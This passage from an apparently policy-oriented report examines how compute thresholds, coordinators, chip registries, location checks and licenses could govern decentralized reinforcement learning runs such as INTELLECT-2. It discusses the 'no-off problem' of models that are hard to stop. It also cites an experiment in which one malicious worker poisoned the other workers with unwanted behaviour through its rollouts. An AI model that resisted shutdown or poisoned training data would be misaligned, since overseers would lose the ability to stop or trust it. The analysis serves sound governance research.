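A second uncertainty is that the guidelines define "training compute" in two ways. To test whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, a provider adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Rollout workers generate text while the trainer updates the parameters, so the workers' compute probably falls outside the narrower definition. INTELLECT-2's training compute would be up to 4 × 10^22 FLOP under the first definition and about 7 × 10^21 under the second.

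The three state laws include "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in the total. Their definitions do not mention rollouts. The most natural reading includes them, since generating attempts is the larger part of reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue that rollouts are data and that only the trainer's computation counts as training.

The method of measurement can matter even more than these definitions. The European Commission accepts two methods if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization, or it can calculate the operations from the size of the model and the number of tokens. The two results should roughly agree for pretraining but can differ widely for rollouts, because slow memory leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle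 during generation.

For example, Reflection's 8,576 rollout chips generated more than 100 million rollouts for its Beam model in four weeks. If the chips were H100s running at 30% of their peak speed, they performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based on the generated text, assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, is only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Even if the rollouts were ten times longer, the chip-based estimate would be 13 times higher. Both sets of assumptions are rough, but a difference that large could place the same run near the EU threshold or far below it.

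### Starting from someone else's model

Decentralized reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that another company pretrained. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

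Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so the one-third threshold is about 2ND. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP. If rollouts count, a project therefore reaches the threshold by generating about as many tokens as the base model was pretrained on. If only the trainer's compute counts, a project with INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training compute would have to generate about 4.5 times as many.

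If a project cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the line is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. INTELLECT-2's upper estimate of 4 × 10^22 is slightly above the second figure, but only if rollouts count. But the project could have estimated its base model's compute from the number of parameters and a plausible amount of training text, which would have made the line much higher.

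A project that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's obligations only for its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new version does too. A project below the threshold has no obligations as a provider, even if its compute and the original model's total more than 10^25 FLOP.

The state laws are less clear about modified models. The compute of the original run counts toward the total, so a small amount of reinforcement learning on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would produce another frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute on the model, and a project that added a thousandth to someone else's run has not used that much itself.

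Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the original developer would not have been responsible for a version of its model made by an unaffiliated person. That person would have been a frontier developer if the new version met the definition. The enacted law doesn't contain this clause.

### A billion rollouts

A worked example shows how far a large open run would be from each threshold. Suppose that volunteers generate a billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of INTELLECT-2:

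- Each token takes 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP.
- Each rollout takes 10,000 times as much, or 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP.
- A billion rollouts take 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Doing this much arithmetic in 100 days would take 250 H100s running at 30% of peak speed. In practice it would take more chips, because memory limits generation.

With INTELLECT-2's ratio, the trainer adds about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 7.8 × 10^23. Estimating the base model's pretraining compute requires assuming a token count. The language models in the Commission's examples were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 18 trillion, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 4.2 × 10^24.

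The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and limit post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to 10^23 FLOP. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight treaty proposals, theirs is the only one with a strict cap on post-training.

| Threshold | Rollouts only | Rollouts and trainer | Including the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (10^26) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4% |
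| EU systemic risk (10^25) | 6% | 8% | 42% |
| EU one-third test (1.2 × 10^24 here) | 56% | 68% | – |
| Draft treaty, all training (10^24) | 64% | 78% | 4.2 times the limit |
| Draft treaty, post-training (10^23) | 6.4 times the limit | 7.8 times the limit | – |

The run stays below all the legal thresholds, even with the base model included. Counting only rollouts, volunteers would have to generate about 16 billion of them to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 160 billion to reach the states' threshold of 10^26. The treaty's post-training cap allows only about 156 million. The cap would also cover models that already exist, whose pretraining a new ban can't undo.

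If the trainer in the example used every rollout instead of about 7% of them, training would take three times as much arithmetic as generation, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The project would then pass the one-third test and become the provider of its model. Longer tasks would have a bigger effect. A billion rollouts of 131,072 tokens, the maximum in *FlashNext-RL*, would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and with the base model the total would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. The growing use of agentic tasks could therefore push reinforcement learning toward that threshold even if models don't get larger.

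Model size is a poor guide to the count. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, so a billion rollouts from it would take about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than in the example, although Beam is nearly 16 times as large as the model used there.

### Who adds up the total

Even if the law counts every rollout, somebody still has to know how many there were, and in an open run hundreds of people own the machines. The European Commission has considered the similar case of a consortium that has a model developed by many people or organizations and places it on the market. The provider is then usually the coordinator, though sometimes the consortium itself. For INTELLECT-2, the provider would presumably be Prime Intellect.

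The coordinator can easily count tokens because the rollouts pass through its systems, but chips are hard to count because many contributors don't declare their hardware. It can estimate the operations used to generate the tokens it received by multiplying their number by twice the number of parameters. The result doesn't depend on who generated the tokens or on what machine. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so the same calculation applies to workers running an 8-bit copy of the model. The coordinator would miss rollouts that workers generated but never uploaded, which should be a minor error unless many machines drop out.

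Predicting total compute is harder because an open project doesn't know how many machines will join, as the dip in participation during the Covenant-72B run showed. The guidelines assume that developers reserve their compute before pretraining begins, and a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. The guidelines partly allow for this uncertainty by telling providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

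New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Contributors to one model could plausibly form such a group, and the state could then treat their combined compute as one developer's. California's definitions contain no equivalent. Even in New York and Illinois, somebody would have to file the report, and it isn't obvious who would do so in a network without a coordinator.

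A volunteer project might also fall outside the EU rules if its release isn't commercial. Placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free. A startup that posts its weights for download probably meets this condition, but a group of hobbyists might not.

Outsiders cannot easily check the figures a company reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical means to verify reported training compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among the factors California must consider under SB 53 when judging who should be covered.

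An open run may be easier to oversee in this respect than a private one, because an outsider could add up the tokens if the project published its accepted files. The main danger is a coordinator who hides the project or has no legal identity. A coordinator who wants attention and volunteers for a project has little reason to hide.

### When a small run matters

An accurate count doesn't help if the important runs are far below the threshold. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's scores a lot with little compute, at least when the model has had no reinforcement learning before. In the grail runs, accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points with a single Nvidia B200 as the trainer. That chip could do roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a month at 30% of its peak. Even if the workers did 4.5 times as much, the total would be about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold.

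Later gains seem to take more compute, since up to 4 × 10^22 FLOP improved INTELLECT-2's already well-trained base model only slightly. The two cases differ in too many ways to give a rate of improvement per FLOP, but they suggest that compute is a poor predictor of what a run achieves, because the starting point matters so much. Both cases also involve small models learning skills that larger ones already had, while the current laws target risks from the most capable models.

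Reinforcement learning matters at that level too. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series share a base model, so a threshold that counted only pretraining would have treated them all alike. Kryś and colleagues describe existing thresholds as based on pretraining compute, but the EU and state laws all include later training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also post-training and even the compute used to run the finished model.

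Outsiders cannot easily determine how much of a leading model's compute goes into reinforcement learning. If all 10,496 of Beam's chips were H100s running at 30% of peak, its four-week run took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three-quarters of the EU threshold, not counting pretraining. An estimate based on the number of tokens could be many times lower. The share of chips assigned to reinforcement learning is therefore a better guide to its importance to the developer than to how much compute it adds to a legal count.

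Fixed thresholds also become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^24 in two years. They worry most about methods that get much more out of fine-tuning or inference, which could arrive with little warning. They see OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on very large training runs. A cap on post-training is one response, but it would be hard to enforce at the 10^23 FLOP they chose. By their own assumptions about speed, 16 H100s, the largest group they would allow outside monitored sites, could reach that level in about ten weeks.

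### A first filter, and other tests

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that they measure danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes them as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk, which regulators can examine more closely. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but prefers it for now, because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

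A threshold of 10^26 operations works reasonably well for identifying the largest developers. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth creates pressure to raise thresholds, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites advice to move the EU's up to 10^26 and review it regularly. Reinforcement learning that uses little compute is a reason to lower them. A single threshold cannot address both concerns, because one low enough to cover a billion rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model would also cover many ordinary models.

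Regulators could instead judge a model by what it can do. The EU already does this in principle. Its legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, and training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. This is the only rule in the four laws that could put the heavier duties on a small but highly capable decentralized run.

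In a run like INTELLECT-2, designation would come too late to stop the model from spreading. Every worker downloads each new version, so strangers would already have copies by the time anyone tested it. A designated provider must also protect the model against cyberattacks, but a project that sends its weights to anyone who joins could hardly keep them secret. Designation could still force the coordinator to assess the risks and report incidents.

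The other alternative is to regulate developers by size or spending, as the state laws partly do with revenue. This spares small companies and is easy to check from accounts, but it assumes that dangerous models come from rich companies. An open network is the clearest exception. The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of that assumption in the findings of SB 53, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

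## Remaining points of control and proposed measures

The machines that generated INTELLECT-2's rollouts were scattered, but one company, Prime Intellect, ran the servers that joined them into a training run. An authority that wanted to question, change or stop the run would have known to contact that company. Prime Intellect plans to replace some of those servers with a decentralized network, and other researchers have proposed rules and chip features that could work even after that change.

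### What Prime Intellect controlled

Jaghouar and colleagues describe how a machine joined the run:

1. The contributor installed Prime Intellect's software, which checked the machine's graphics chips, memory, storage and internet connection.
2. The software sent these details and the machine's internet address to the discovery service, a list of machines that had signed up. It also registered the machine on a shared ledger, a record that many computers keep together so that no single one controls it.
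3. The orchestrator, the program that handed out the work, regularly looked for new machines on the list and sent them signed invitations.
4. After a check against the ledger, the invitation made the machine an active contributor.
5. The machine then sent the orchestrator a regular signal and received its tasks in reply. If it missed too many signals, it lost its place and had to register again.

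INTELLECT-2 was permissionless because the orchestrator invited every suitable machine. But no machine could start without an invitation, so the company could have screened contributors by choice or if required by law. It also knew what hardware they had, at least as reported by the software on their machines.

| Part | What it controlled or recorded | What an authority could require |
|---|---|---|
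| Trainer | Every change to the weights | Reports on compute, safety tests during the run, a halt on request |
| Validators | Which rollouts the trainer could use | Records of accepted and rejected files, so that inspectors can count the tokens |
| Relay servers | Who received new weights | Delivery only to approved contributors, and no delivery of a version that fails a test |
| Orchestrator | Who took part and what they worked on | Identity checks before an invitation, a halt to new tasks |
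| Discovery service | Hardware and internet addresses | Preservation of the list, and disclosure under a court order |
| Shared ledger | The run's owner and each worker's contributions | Little, because Prime Intellect did not host it |

An order to the trainer would be the most effective, because only the trainer changes the weights. An order to the discovery service would be the most intrusive, because it would reveal volunteers' internet addresses. Only the orchestrator could see these addresses, partly to protect the volunteers from attacks. The owner and the contributors signed their actions with cryptographic addresses on the ledger, so the ledger would help an investigator who could match those addresses to people.

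INTELLECT-2 was too small to trigger duties like these under any compute threshold, so a government would need a new rule. Enforcing it could be cheap because it would apply to one company. If the company refused to comply, the government could turn to its suppliers, such as Cloudflare, which shields online services from attack and carried the run's connections.

### If the center disappears

Jaghouar and colleagues describe the central orchestrator and discovery service as possible single points of failure. They plan to replace both with a distributed hash table, a directory shared among the participating machines. Each machine stores a small part of the directory and the addresses of others through which it can look up the rest, so a new machine can find the run by contacting any member.

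Under the plan, nobody would send invitations or hold the full list of machines. But the plan does not cover the trainer, and whoever controls the trainer can stop the learning. Without new weights from the trainer, the workers would keep generating text from a model that no longer changes.

An order to stop the trainer would end one organization's run, but it would not remove the model. Prime Intellect published its code and data, and every worker had a recent copy of the weights, so another organization with a similar cluster could have continued training from those weights. The same limit applies to any openly released model.

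According to Kryś and colleagues, a training run has no central control only if no server synchronizes the model and no organization assigns and monitors the work. In such a network, the run continues when a machine fails, because the other machines reorganize and give any replacement its instructions. The open runs that have trained a single large model so far still had trusted parts.

| Design | Likely developer | Who could stop the training |
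|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 as it ran | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| Shared directory, one trainer | The trainer's operator | The trainer's operator |
| Several trainers with different owners | The owners together, or whoever organizes them | Enough owners to make training too slow |
| No central parts | Unclear | Most of the contributors, acting together |

Even if a run used several trainers, an authority would have only a few people to approach. Trainers need so much memory and bandwidth that they would probably be in a handful of data centers. The owners might also count as a single developer under the laws of New York and Illinois.

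When a training run has no central parts, no one involved fits the role of developer well. The programmers may have only published code that others ran. The address listed as the run's owner may not be traceable to a person. A volunteer who did a thousandth of the work can neither test the model nor recall it. A legislature could require every large run to name a responsible person before it starts, but this would affect only projects willing to obey.

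### The no-off problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), a NeurIPS workshop position paper, examines a network designed to have no owner who could stop it. Long works at Pluralis Research, which later trained Pluralis-8B. In "protocol learning", contributors supply compute in return for part ownership of a model. They earn credentials for using the model and can pass these on to customers.

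Each machine would hold only a piece of the model, and assembling a usable copy would cost at least as much as training a new one. Long considers this necessary because anyone who could take the weights could offer the model more cheaply from a single data center. The contributors' credentials would then be worthless, and few people would join.

These features also make the model hard to switch off. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but this model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, nearly all participants would have to give up their income and leave within a short time, and outsiders would have to turn down the same income. Long adds that a model able to influence people could attract new machines, even if it had no awareness or goals of its own.

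Long describes two last resorts for stopping a decentralized training run. If the network checks only a sample of the work and punishes cheaters by taking their deposits, an opponent with enough money could keep joining and submitting bad updates until the run failed. Better verification would make the run more reliable and this attack harder. If checking became nearly perfect with little overhead, the attack would no longer work, and physically disrupting communications might be the only option left.

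Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of protocol learning, but argues that decentralization still reduces the overall danger from advanced models. Companies would have less reason to race, because pooled compute would exceed what any of them owned. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of renting access to one. The training data and methods would be public, so users would know what went into the model. Nobody could privately remove the model's safeguards, because nobody could extract the weights.

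The claim about racing depends on scale. Long's main evidence is the Bitcoin network's electricity use, but in late 2025 the largest decentralized training runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. A network of that size is one more competitor and gives the big companies no reason to slow down. Those companies could also join the network with their own clusters, and Long accepts that participants with more compute would have more influence.

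Long also overstates the case in claiming that public data and methods would entirely remove the risk of hidden flaws. In the experiments by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, a single malicious machine out of four taught the others unwanted behavior, even though its rollouts were visible. Openness makes such attacks easier to investigate, but accepting work from strangers also makes them possible.

The argument about safeguards does not apply to INTELLECT-2, which gave every worker a full copy of the weights. Even in the network that Long proposes, the feature that protects the safeguards also makes the model hard to stop, because the participants would have to agree to shut down a model that was earning them money.

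Kryś and colleagues consider the no-off problem serious but see no clear solution yet. They point out that governments still have some control over open models, because serving a model to many users takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large clusters. A network that could run models as well as train them across many owners' machines would weaken that control. In decentralized reinforcement learning, the finished model is therefore a greater concern than the training run, which today stops when its trainer does.

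### The case for decentralization

Supporters of decentralized training hope that cheap, collectively owned models will make people and countries less dependent on a few companies. Kryś and colleagues see this as a possible protection against economic and political disempowerment. INTELLECT-2 is free to download, but so was its base model, so the run did little to widen access. If the companies that now release their weights stopped doing so, decentralized training would matter more, both for access and as a way dangerous abilities could spread.

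Another hoped-for benefit is access to private data. Owners of conversations, car data or camera recordings are reluctant to hand them to AI companies, but they might let a model train on them locally. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized methods may have an advantage here, and countries could cooperate without sending data across borders.

INTELLECT-2 took its training problems from a common pool, and its workers uploaded the full text of their rollouts, so a rollout about a private document could reveal its contents. Methods such as DiLoCo are better suited to training on private data, because the sites exchange only changes to the weights. But each site needs training hardware, which rules out most households.

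Spreading the computation does not automatically spread decision-making power. Prime Intellect chose the base model, the tasks and the rewards for INTELLECT-2, while contributors supplied compute. Long's proposal would give contributors a say, but roughly in proportion to the compute they brought. The clearest benefit so far is transparency, because researchers can examine INTELLECT-2's training data and code, whereas leading companies rarely publish theirs.

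Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, but they recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the leading ones and defenses keep up. By that standard, INTELLECT-2 added very little risk.

### Measures built into chips

Some proposed measures apply to the chips themselves, so they don't depend on finding a coordinator. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that pretraining spread over many small sites could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds even if each site stayed below the proposed monitoring limits. Rahman rates the possible countermeasures as follows:

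| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
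| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are for pretraining, and several would be lower for reinforcement learning because rollout workers need less hardware and send less data.

In a chip registry, owners report when they acquire, sell or scrap a chip. Rahman expects this to work well because spreading pretraining over many sites wastes compute, so the organizer needs more chips and has more trouble finding enough unregistered ones. Spreading out rollouts wastes much less compute, so the argument is weaker for reinforcement learning.

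A chip registry would show who owned the eight-chip servers in a run like Covenant-72B, though not that the owners were training the same model. Registering data-center chips would be fairly cheap because sellers already keep records. But a run can also use older, unregistered chips, and a registry that included gaming cards would have to cover millions of home computers.

Location verification shows whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away.

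The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill that aims to stop chip smuggling to China and could make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills likely to join the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

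The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately agreed that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

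The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that building location checks into chips could give attackers a way into the systems that depend on those chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the checks would protect privacy and let the United States approve more exports without increasing smuggling.

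The Chip Security Act would do little about an open training run. It covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not reach a machine that an American volunteer bought in the United States. A chip abroad that generates rollouts in its approved location would pass every check. The law would matter mainly if some contributors were using smuggled chips.

Time-limited licenses would make a chip stop working unless an authority renewed its permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which each chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

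A license of this kind would cover rollouts as well as training because it counts all computation. It is also the only measure here that could stop a run with no central parts, but the authority would first have to identify the participating chips. Refusing all renewals would shut down hospitals and banks along with the training run. Foreign governments might also be unwilling to buy chips that another country could turn off.

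*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip counting of computation among the mechanisms that still need research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by 4 more years for enough of the new chips to spread. If development started now, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034. By then, according to the survey, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies, which would make the rules harder to impose.

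A cheaper option would be to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. The survey suggests aiming for tamper-evident chips rather than tamper-proof ones, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.

Limits on communication between chips would be the least useful. One proposal, often called a "fixed set", lets chips exchange data at high speed only within an approved group. This would hinder pretraining across several groups but would barely affect rollout workers, because their weight updates are small. A fixed set could limit the size of model each worker can hold, since large models need several closely connected chips, but a server with eight B200s could still hold very large ones. Rahman rejects caps on ordinary internet connections because they would slow other users' connections too.

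### Inspections, informants and export controls

Inspectors could learn more from one visit to the trainer than from visits to hundreds of homes. The trainer has the weights, the accepted rollouts and the logs. The run cannot continue without it, but losing a few workers would hardly affect an asynchronous run. The main difficulty would be that governments need legal authority to enter a private company's premises.

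Inspections work best as a surprise, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips elsewhere. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version of the bill approved in March mentions only "periodic" audits, as one of several options, and allows up to a year before any mechanism becomes mandatory. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal background, contrasts the bill's approach with nuclear inspections.

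Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and Rahman rates them the least burdensome measure. Their value grows with the number of people who know about a project. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rahman proposes a similar program for unauthorized training runs.

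An open run has many contributors, but most know little beyond the software on their own machines. The employees who run the trainer would be much better informants. They could, for example, report a coordinator who understated the compute or hid the model's purpose. Prime Intellect announced INTELLECT-2 publicly, so no informant would have been needed to reveal that the run existed.

Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country can obtain. Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay relevant, since a decentralized run needs just as many chips as a centralized one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more skeptical. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors.

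Export controls would reduce the number of good chips that contributors in restricted countries could offer to an open run, but would not prevent anyone there from downloading the finished model. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that the rules should give more weight to memory speed and to the connections inside a server. Memory speed matters most for generating rollouts, but the rule the US government adopted in November 2026 sets its limit by arithmetic speed.

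### The objection to governing compute at all

Some critics think the difficulty of these measures shows that compute governance is the wrong approach. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* describes AI as a collection of applications that run on a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software. Mueller examines five proposals for governing AI and concludes that they would require control over all four parts of this system, or "total control of distributed computing". An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), warns that such control would harm free expression and competition and concentrate power.

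Supporters of compute governance accept part of this. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* cautions that being able to govern AI through compute does not mean governments should always do so. But total control is not always necessary, since an order to one company would have been enough to stop INTELLECT-2.

Mueller's objection is much stronger when a training run has no central parts and uses ordinary hardware. To find out whether a network as large as Folding@home was training a model, a government would have to register or monitor computers in people's homes, and few democracies would accept that.

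Mueller instead recommends rules for specific uses of AI. A rule against using a model to discriminate between job applicants, for example, applies no matter who trained the model or where. It requires no knowledge of chips and places no burden on volunteers. But rules on use take effect only after a model is available, and they are weak against people who intend to break the law. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the mere availability of some models is dangerous, in which case rules on use would come too late. Otherwise, the controls on compute may not justify their burdens.

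Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, also doubts that better technology would solve the problem. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the group argues that governments would not trust each other enough to stop developing AI, and that a pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". The group had tried to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and learned that knowing what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to it. The Chip Security Act shows a similar problem within one country. Its sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology existed, but Congress was still negotiating the bill in December 2026.
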